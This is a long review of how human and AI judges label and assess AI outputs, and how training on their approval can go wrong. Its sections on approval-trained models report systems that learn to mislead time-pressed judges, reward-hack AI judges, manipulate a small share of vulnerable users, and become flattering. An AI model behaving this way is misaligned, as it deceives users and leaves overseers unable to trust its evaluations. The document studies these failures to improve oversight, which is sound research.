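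Wrong views can also spread when the people who are right are more confident. Carro and colleagues had panels of three to seven judges deliberate about AI debates they had read. In panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their view more often than those in an incorrect minority accepted the correct answer, even when the correct minority was more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. One possible reason is that similar judges find the same bad arguments convincing, so nobody on the panel challenges those arguments.

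A developer can measure a and b by recording judges' verdicts before and after discussion on test items with known answers. If judges abandon right answers about as often as wrong ones, the discussion is not worth their time.

### A chatbot as the discussion partner

Bringing people together for a discussion takes time, and some participants in the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues spent four hours labelling and discussing ten items. Khadar and colleagues replaced the other people in the discussion with a chatbot based on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They told it to behave like Socrates, asking people to explain and defend their labels without bringing in outside knowledge. Each of 133 online participants labelled one sentence about where somebody had lived or died and one product review that might be sarcastic. They discussed both with the chatbot and could then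 change their labels.

On the 21 sentences with known answers, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%. This amounts to eight more correct labels out of 71. The published percentages also show that all of the improvement came from sentences that did not express the relationship:

| Right answer | Correct before the chat | Correct after the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship expressed | 18 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
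| Relationship not expressed | 20 of 45 | 29 of 45 |

Someone who always answered "not expressed" would have been right 63% of the time, almost as often as the participants after their chats. The chatbot sometimes told people, wrongly, that a sentence had to state the relationship outright, which would have pushed them towards that answer. The gain may therefore partly reflect more reluctance to say that a relationship was expressed, instead of better reading. Khadar and colleagues compared their results with the 2018 data and did not include a group that reconsidered its answers without the chatbot.

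Confidence rose much more than accuracy. Across both tasks, the share of labels that people felt "very sure" about rose from 57.5% to 85.3%. The chatbot's most common kind of message approved the participant's label, which probably contributed to the rise. Most participants liked the conversations, but one compared the chatbot to "an echo chamber". A developer who weighted verdicts by confidence would give these labels more weight, probably in part because the chatbot had approved them.

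### AI models in place of the experts

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could replace all the participants in a discussion, using transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had sorted 825 of the tutors' remarks into 30 categories, such as giving a hint or praising a result. They initially disagreed on 336 remarks, then discussed them and agreed on a label for each.

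He and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the experts' original labels for those 336 remarks. Each copy took one expert's side, and they debated for up to ten rounds. The outcome matched the experts' eventual consensus in 52.1% of cases, or 47.6% when each copy also received a description of its expert drawn from that person's doctoral thesis. Tossing a coin would have matched the consensus 50% of the time if it was always one of the two original labels. The researchers counted unresolved debates as wrong. Excluding those debates would raise the two results to about 59% and 53%.

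In another test, the copies received the descriptions of the experts but not the experts' labels, and labelled all 825 remarks themselves. They disagreed with each other on 110. Debate settled 100 of these disputes, but the result matched the experts' consensus on only 24 of the 110 remarks (21.8%). These were disputes between the two copies, so this figure does not show how well models would settle the experts' own disputes without seeing their labels.

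The two experts disagreed on 41% of the remarks, but the copies disagreed on only 13%. Where the copies agreed from the start, the published figures imply that they matched the experts' consensus only about 44% of the time. Giving two copies of one model different descriptions did not make them judge like two different people. He and colleagues found that labels differed more between models given the same description than between copies of one model given different descriptions.

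A newer model might match the experts more often. But a developer would still have to check its decisions against those of real experts, because a simulated panel can settle nearly every dispute and still usually be wrong.

### Finding out why judges disagree

Before asking judges to settle a disagreement, it helps to know what caused it. Suppose a parent asks an AI system whether a nine-year-old can walk to school alone, and mentions that the route crosses a main road. The system says yes. One judge approves of the answer and another does not. Their disagreement could have any of four causes:

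| Cause | In this example | What happens when they give reasons | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | One judge overlooked the main road | That judge sees the mistake and may change the verdict | Correct the verdict |
| Missing knowledge | Neither is sure what the law says | They identify a fact to check | Look it up or ask a specialist |
| Vague instructions | "Helpful" could mean a clear answer or a list of risks | They find that they are applying different rules | Rewrite the instructions and judge again |
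| Differing values | They disagree about how much independence children should have | They understand each other and still disagree | Record both verdicts |

A disagreement may have several causes at once, and a judge may not know which one applies. Schaekermann and colleagues let people mark a disagreement as irresolvable, and according to Khadar and colleagues, about 3% of labels changed to that option after discussion. The share was almost the same for sarcasm, which has no agreed definition, and for sentences about where people had lived or died, which have official rules. A developer therefore cannot assume that every dispute in a rule-based task has an answer that everyone will accept.

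Researchers can separate mistakes from reasonable differences by asking judges to look again. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a dataset built this way. Four annotators decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. They then assessed whether every label and its explanation made sense, producing 7,732 assessments of 1,933 explanations. A label was probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, and a difference is probably legitimate if other annotators accept the explanation for a label they did not choose. But four people with similar backgrounds might all reject a reasonable reading that none of them shares.

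Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a small pilot in which the organisers check whether each disagreement came from a mistake, unclear guidelines or the judges' own beliefs. They can then address the mistakes and clarify the guidelines before paying for thousands of labels. How much legitimate disagreement to expect depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, but people may reasonably differ about what an unclear photograph shows, and they have to draw on their own experience to decide whether a remark is sexist.

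More detailed instructions can make people agree on an answer that makes little sense. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers pursued agreement so single-mindedly that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. Their annotators could apply the definition consistently, but it no longer matched what most viewers mean by violence.

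When the instructions are the problem, disagreement can show which part to fix. In their main experiment, He and colleagues had six AI models label tutors' remarks, then asked the two experts to label 120 of the remarks on which the models disagreed and to explain their labels. The experts could not see the models' answers. Another model used the experts' reasons to revise an early version of the instructions. With the revised instructions, the six models' combined labels matched the experts' 64.9% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the early version and 57.8% for a version the experts had refined over six months.

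Each expert spent less than three hours on the 120 remarks, but they had already worked on the project for months. A new team might give less useful reasons. The experiment also tested how well AI models followed the instructions, and people might find a different version of the instructions easier to use.

### One label or several

Some disagreements have to be settled. If the deadline for an appeal is 28 days, an answer of 60 days is wrong, whatever the judge's background. Keeping every verdict would also keep the careless ones. Kraus and Kroll criticise the view that all answers to a subjective question are equally valid, because people get tired and misread subjective questions too. Even when opinions differ for good reasons, someone may have to decide whether a product can give a certain answer.

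In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue against using a single label. They reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and argue that researchers too often treat disagreement as a technical fault and remove it. One study in their review found that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. Another found that men rating how safe a street feels miss risks that women experience. Suppose eight of ten judges are men who call a street safe, and the other two are women who do not. A majority vote would record the street as safe and drop the women's verdicts from the training data. A discussion could have the same result if the women gave in to end the argument.

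Munir and colleagues also point out that workers who fear losing pay may give the answer they think the client wants. High agreement would then partly reflect that fear, which is a serious problem for managers who use agreement to decide whom to keep. The review gives many examples of how single labels can hide people's views, but it does not measure how often keeping those views would have changed a trained system. The researchers also needed single decisions in their own work, so when they disagreed about whether to include a paper, they discussed it until they reached a consensus.

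One compromise is to keep the full spread of verdicts. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition in which AI systems had to predict either the distribution of a group's answers or each person's answer. In one example, four people used a scale from −5 to 5 to rate how close in meaning the questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are. Their answers of −3, −1, 4 and 5 average 1.25, which suggests mild similarity, although nobody gave an answer close to that. The separate ratings show that two people considered the questions different and two considered them nearly the same.

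Keeping every judge's verdict does not by itself protect the minority during training. If 60% of judges prefer answer A and the developer keeps all their verdicts, the Bradley-Terry formula scores A about 0.4 points above B. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the reward model is trained as if everyone preferred A, and the gap can grow much larger. The full set reflects the judges' preferences more accurately, but A scores higher either way, so a system trained to maximise that score will tend to give A to everyone, including the 40% who prefer B. To serve them, the developer has to use the disagreement, for example by training the system to ask what the user wants or to present both views.

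### What the judge's verdict stands for

Whether to settle a disagreement also depends on why the developer asked people to judge. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for judges. Under *extension*, judges apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under *evidence*, they help the designers find something out, such as a fact or what a community believes. Under *authority*, they help decide how the system should behave, and designers who disagree with their decision still have reason to follow it.

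Each role calls for different judges. A developer who wants judges to extend its own preferences should choose people who can predict those preferences, and can check their work against its own answers. Evidence about a medical fact should come from people who know medicine, while evidence about public opinion requires a representative sample. Judges who serve as an authority should also be a random or representative group, because a few crowd workers have no obvious right to decide for everyone else. Coyne adds that agreement between judges is a sensible check when they are looking for a fact or applying the designers' rules, but makes little sense as a test when they represent a divided public, since they ought to disagree.

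The same distinction helps to decide when judges should talk to each other. If they are applying company policy, the designers can settle the dispute. If they are looking for a fact, discussion is useful when it reveals a mistake or a source that somebody can check. But if the developer wants to know what the public thinks, it should collect verdicts before any discussion, because debating a question may make the judges' views less like the public's. Judges with authority may reasonably deliberate before voting, as a legislature does. They do not all have to agree, and a majority vote is a common way to decide, though Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt whether it binds the minority.

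A single answer from an AI system can involve all of these roles, so Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into parts. For the question about walking to school, a lawyer could check the law, and the designers could decide how long the answer should be. A representative panel could consider whether the system should give parents a recommendation at all. The developer would have to agree in advance to follow the panel's decision. If it overrules the panel whenever it dislikes the result, the panel has no real authority, and the developer is only asking its members to guess what the developer wants.

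## Experiments with models trained to win approval

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the AI system stayed the same while people judged its outputs. During training, the system changes in response to their judgements, so a judge who did well on a fixed set of outputs may do much worse on the trained system's outputs.

### How a judge gets worse without changing

Suppose a system gets half of its questions wrong, and a judge accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 wrong answers, 80 are clumsy and 20 are plausible. The judge accepts 5% of the clumsy ones (4 answers) and 30% of the plausible ones (6 answers). Assume the system cannot learn to get more questions right, and that after each round of training its wrong answers have the same mix of clumsy and plausible as those the judge accepted in the previous round. After one round, 40% of the wrong answers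 are clumsy and 60% are plausible, so the judge accepts 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20% of them.

| Rounds of training | Plausible share of wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 55% | 95% |
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 27.5% | 64% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 29.5% | 65% | 85% |

The judge applies the same standards throughout. A developer who looked only at approval would think the system was improving, although it still gets half its questions wrong.

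The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts rises towards 30%, the acceptance rate for the most convincing kind, however rare that kind was at the start. Suppose the judge always accepts a kind of wrong answer that initially makes up one in 1,000 wrong answers. A test with 100 wrong answers would probably include none of that kind, but training could eventually make it common.

Real training also teaches a system to give more right answers where it can, which limits the damage. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the difference between approval and accuracy as

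approval − accuracy = (share of answers that are wrong × share of those accepted) − (share that are right × share of those rejected)

Approval can therefore exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers. The gap is at most 10 percentage points for a system that is right 90% of the time, but it could reach 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time.

### The first measurement with human judges

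*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured this effect on real people in two tasks. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own test cases. The researchers knew the right answers because other people had studied the passages without a time limit and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

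The judges assessed outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues trained models with two reward models, one trained on earlier judges' verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other on preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated judges in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. None of the models were trained on verdicts from the people who later judged their outputs.

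| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports a change of −1.8 points in the case where approval rose by 9.4. In the first row, the judges were wrong more than half the time once the model had been trained. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions cannot explain the rise.

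The judges put in at least as much effort with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before (558 seconds compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, made more errors after training, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and the judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect.

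The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. At 240 words a minute, a judge could read only about a fifth of a passage in three minutes.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up may have produced much of the effect. The software cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of cases too little information remained to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could not recognise the right answers. The system therefore had little chance of learning those answers, but it could still earn more reward by arguing more convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, each resulting model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

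They then corrected these faults in the reading task with the general reward model, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but left the text out again, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so most of the gain came from letting the system and the reward model read the story.

Wen's team responds in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They say that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

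The critics corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the corrected model's remaining errors. Suppose they accepted 70% of them, as in the original experiment. Since 28% of the answers would be wrong, accepted errors would make up about 20% of all answers. The original model was wrong about half the time, and accepted errors made up about 23% of its answers before training and 35% afterwards. On this assumption, the corrected training would slightly reduce accepted errors, even though the remaining errors would be harder to spot.

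The original experiment remains good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model whose reward could not detect errors, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. Researchers worry most about systems that know more than their judges, whereas in this experiment the judges had the whole passage and the system had usually trained on only the beginning.

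### Where approval and accuracy come apart

Many of the newer experiments use AI models as judges, which makes it practical to repeat the training many times. Zhou trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model had to answer with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of its wrong answers that it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between approval and accuracy did not widen.

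When the same model could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time before training, and afterwards approval was only about nine points above accuracy. On questions about common misconceptions, where the model was right 89% of the time, approval stayed below accuracy. Chandna and colleagues' result fits this pattern, since their system learned to give right answers once it had the information to find them. Training on approval seems most dangerous on tasks the system usually fails and cannot easily learn. That is not reassuring, because developers particularly want better human judgement for tasks at the edge of a system's ability.

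An average can also hide harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who read 50 conversations chosen at random would expect to see one with a vulnerable user.

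*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that approval and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the trained model made more unverified claims and true but misleading statements, and used more vague wording and empty rhetoric.

Some evidence also comes from products. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in practice, but they consider the evidence much weaker for training on paid judges' verdicts.

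### Confident tone and missed errors

A text's tone can raise approval without making the text more accurate. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had AI models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowd workers marked the errors in each text, another scored its overall quality, and a third rated how assertive it sounded. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

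The crowd workers missed some factual errors in every condition, and missed more when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with the quality scores (0.68). This alone does not prove that people reward a confident tone, since better answers may also sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, but the researchers knew what they were testing for, and their checks were not an independent standard.

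In the same study, factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals to answer. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalise refusals more than false statements. Hosking and colleagues also compared models at the same level of perceived quality and found that Llama 2, which had undergone extensive RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others. They call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in many other ways.

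Judges cannot safely trust a model's confident tone, which is only weak evidence that an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models expressed no doubt in 75.3% of their wrong answers. They hedged in the other 24.7%, compared with 11.1% of their right answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers.

People can usually tell how certain a text sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), annotators matched the agreed label for an answer's certainty between 79% and 93% of the time. The study's main conclusion is that people rely too much on models that sound surer than they should.

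Hedging an AI's wrong statements could help people reject them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers knew which of an AI's turns were wrong and added hedges to only those turns. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones received them, and the changes in acceptance were not statistically significant. Knowing where to express doubt is therefore harder than getting people to respond to it.

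### What persuasion in conversation implies for judges

A system that talks to its judge can persuade the judge through conversation as well as by sounding confident. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

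Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points more than the unrelated chat did. The best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants moved them by 7.2 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, achieved 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

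The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. In the first experiment, it averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received about eight hours of further coaching.

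These results do not show that AI systems can persuade judges to accept false claims, or how often. The experiments measured changes of opinion on policy proposals, which have no correct answer to check against, and someone who changes their mind after learning a relevant fact may be reasoning well. The participants were also not trying to find errors, and they talked with the AI system, whereas a judge may only read its finished answer.

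A smaller experiment addresses that question more directly because its claims were true or false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants met an assistant that kept arguing for wrong answers. They noticed that it was often wrong, rating it 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while participants with a helpful assistant rated theirs 3.0. It still persuaded people 61% of the time on the last question, significantly more often than chance. Across the experiment, accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

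Hackenburg and colleagues' results matter most for procedures in which an AI system argues with or for the judge, such as debate. If even champion debaters are less persuasive than current AI systems, experiments with human stand-ins probably understate how persuasive a trained AI debater could be, as Irving and Askell feared. The results also suggest limiting the length of arguments, but a limit would restrict honest debaters too, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether shorter messages make judges more accurate.

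### How the remedies hold up under training

Wen and colleagues used judges who were better than a typical crowd. They hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a training phase, dropping those with very low accuracy or a habit of agreeing with the model. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20. They also paid judges more for correct verdicts. These measures did not prevent the rise in errors, and because there was no unscreened group, the experiment does not show whether the measures limited it.

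Researchers have directly varied the ability of AI judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems and used different AI judges to supply the reward. The table shows one of these models with three judges from the same family. Wang first set each judge's standard so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers.

| Judge's size, in parameters | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Trained model's accuracy, start and end |
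|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

The best judge remained the best, but by the end it accepted about as many wrong answers as the worst judge had at the start. The judges probably caused the falls in accuracy in the other two rows. The flat accuracy in the last row is not necessarily due to the judge, because this small model did not clearly improve even when it was rewarded for correct answers.

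A judge's score before training only roughly predicted how it would perform afterwards. Two judges from different families were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start, but after training one accepted 76% of wrong answers and the other 86%. If human judges vary in the same way, a screening test on ordinary outputs would not reliably identify the people who would accept the fewest wrong answers after training.

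Practice might help people more than screening does. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants became better over repeated trials at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, even when the AI sounded most confident on the answers it was least likely to get right. But the misleading signal followed a fixed pattern, and a system in training may change its pattern as the judges learn it.

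Most tests of interfaces have used models that were not trained against the interface. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was very high when people saw only an explanation in favour of the answer, and lowest when they saw the answer's merits and demerits. The programming judges in Wen and colleagues' study had a more powerful aid, because they could run the code, but they still accepted many more wrong programs after the model was trained to win approval.

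Zhou also tested changing the judge's procedure during training, again with an AI judge. When told to recalculate the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will accept a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake. When this kind of judge supplied the reward, its acceptance of wrong answers stayed at zero throughout training.

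People could also commit to an answer before seeing the model's, but they would have to stick to it. Recchia and colleagues' participants gave their own probabilities first and still grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. They were free to revise their views, whereas Zhou's judge had to reject any answer that differed from its own. Such a strict rule works only where the judge can solve the problem and it is easy to check whether two answers match, so it can't be used for essays or most research plans.

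*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also tested debate under training pressure, using AI judges, and found that it helped. The paper still expects debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. It also cautions that its judge and debaters were similar models, and that a person overseeing a far more capable system might fail in different ways.

Zhou ran the closest test of a panel, in which three AI judges from different families assessed a model's answers and an answer counted as accepted only if all three approved it. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 55% afterwards. The judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes had been independent. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward did not solve the problem either.

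A panel should do better against weaknesses that few of its members share. If 2% of judges are vulnerable to a certain kind of manipulation and a developer picks three at random, two or more of them will be vulnerable only about 0.12% of the time, so the others will nearly always outvote a vulnerable judge. None of these experiments trained a model against a panel of people, whether its members voted separately, discussed the answers or used the Delphi method.

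Such an experiment would need a separate model for each remedy, trained on verdicts from judges who used that remedy, and an ordinary group of judges for comparison. The researchers would also need questions whose answers were known but kept from the judges and out of the training process. Zhou used a hidden answer key to track approval and accuracy at each stage. A developer can do the same on any task where some answers are known, and treat it as a reason to stop training if approval rises but accuracy does not.

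## Labelling in practice: records, interviews and surveys

Most of the experiments described so far simulate the work of judging AI outputs. Developers' records come from the real work, but nearly all their figures measure agreement, and few projects had a comparison group. Interviews and observation help explain the figures by showing how managers choose judges and how pay and targets affect verdicts.

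### How early projects chose their judges

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a labelling company, Scale, which mixed benchmark items with the real ones and tracked how each worker did on them. The two were indistinguishable at first, but the benchmark items began to look different as training changed the model's outputs, so workers could have learned to spot them. Workers agreed with the researchers on 38% to 44% of items, depending on the task. They were picking the best of several texts, so chance agreement would have been below 50%.

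In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few people to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and drafted instructions for a larger group. New judges did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept judges who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later fired the lowest performers. They paid judges by the hour rather than per comparison.

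Before reading the original post, judges also had to write down what they thought each summary meant. A summary such as "she told her sister she was moving out" does not make clear who is moving, but someone who has just read the post may not notice the ambiguity.

On the comparisons that the researchers judged most often, judges agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across all the training data, two judges agreed on 72% of comparisons. Taking the majority vote of three judges raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

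These figures are about what we would expect if most of the disagreement were random. Two judges who are each right 83% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 72% of comparisons. A majority of three such judges is right about 92% of the time, and agrees with a researcher who is right 83% of the time on 78% of comparisons. But the figures would look the same if the judges and researchers also shared a bias.

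Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one verdict per comparison to get as many comparisons as possible. Leaving out the judges who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model. Low-confidence verdicts were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. These results support collecting many imperfect verdicts, at least when the errors are mostly random. However, the researchers tested the reward model against other human verdicts, so they could not detect errors that all the judges shared.

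*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the four tests OpenAI used to hire about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates marked sensitive content, such as toxic or violent text, and ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers compared these labels and rankings with their own and looked for at least 75% agreement, though not as a strict cutoff. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

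*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an early Anthropic project in which researchers selected workers mainly for the variety and sophistication of their dialogues with the AI, and did not filter them by agreement. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the AI would also be good at judging its answers.

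The table compares the three projects. The last column converts agreement into kappa, assuming judges chose each of two answers equally often.

| Judges | Whom they agreed with | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, trained and filtered | Researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT, screened | One another | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, not screened | One another | 77.3% | 0.55 |
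| Bai and colleagues, chosen for their writing | Researchers | About 63% | 0.26 |

These figures are not enough to conclude that filtering by agreement works and choosing good writers does not. Anthropic's judges compared replies in open-ended conversations, while Stiennon's compared short summaries, which may be easier to agree about. The InstructGPT figures are even harder to explain, because the people who had *not* taken the screening tests agreed with one another more often than those who had. OpenAI had designed the tests partly to find people who notice sensitive content, and such people may also find more to disagree about. The two groups' work may have differed in other ways too.

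### When agreement rises for other reasons

Instructions can change verdicts even if the judges stay the same. OpenAI told judges to put helpfulness first while collecting InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A judge could rank a clear explanation of how to do something dangerous above other responses under the first instructions but below them under the second.

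Splitting a question into parts can also raise agreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.7% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, and they also agreed more often with the researchers. One likely reason is that an overall preference requires each person to weigh helpfulness against safety, and people weigh the two differently.

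Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, ran two pilots, each with 40 crowdworkers, to prepare for labelling online comments for qualities such as respect, curiosity and moral outrage. In the first pilot, Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the qualities. In the second, after the researchers refined the definitions, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.43. Better definitions probably helped, although the pilots were small.

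For the main project, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues used a staffing agency to hire two groups of four people in the United States. They interviewed each candidate for half an hour and asked them to explain their labels aloud. The recruits attended three 90-minute training sessions, worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks, and met a researcher weekly to discuss hard examples. They earned $15 an hour, which rose to $18 for the group that worked faster with good agreement. If all eight worked their full hours at the base rate, their wages came to about $20,400, or $1.70 for each of the 11,973 comments, excluding bonuses and the researchers' time. The researchers report higher agreement than with ordinary crowdwork. But they changed the people, pay, training, definitions and amount of discussion at once, so the results don't show which of these changes was worth the money.

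The way researchers count agreement can make it seem to improve. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2020), Geiger, Yu and colleagues had students label research papers in two rounds. The share of answers on which all labellers initially agreed rose from 67% to 85%. The researchers had improved the instructions by the second round, but as few as two people now checked each paper instead of five, and they could see a summary of the earlier labels. The smaller number of labellers would raise the figure by itself, because two people are unanimous more often than five.

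A developer could use four groups to separate the effect of better judges from the effect of better instructions. It would randomly assign experienced judges to either the old or the revised instructions, and do the same with new judges. All four groups would then judge the same items, including some with known answers. None of the records above includes such a test.

### From crowdworkers to paid professionals

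Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular AI models. Demand for people who can judge mathematics or code is so high that buyers must book them weeks ahead. Human work has also moved towards writing prompts and handling tasks at the limit of what the models can do.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer had released an open model with all of its human preference data and an account of how that data was collected. The largest recent public collections are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, including HelpSteer3-Preference, which covers a range of tasks and languages.

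UPHELD, a dataset for testing how well AI systems hold a conversation, provides more recent evidence on agreement among paid judges. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), who all work for the freelance marketplace Upwork, describe it in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. They hired professional writers to write conversations about everyday tasks such as choosing a phone or following a recipe. At each turn, an AI model also wrote its own next reply. Five judges, hired through an agency, compared this with the writer's reply without knowing which was which. They rated how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the AI's reply was a reasonable way to continue.

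The researchers collected more than 150,000 labels and limited each judge to 2,000 replies, so at least 77 people must have taken part. The average kappa was 0.33, and all five judges agreed on only about a quarter of the items. (The paper is inconsistent about the number of conversation turns, which it puts at about 9,200 in one place and over 30,000 in another.)

One of the published examples helps explain the disagreement. A customer is choosing a truck, and the AI replies with a numbered list of six questions on topics such as passengers, fuel and budget. One judge marked this as not a reasonable continuation. Six questions at once may be too many for a friendly chat, but another judge could think a good salesperson would ask all of them.

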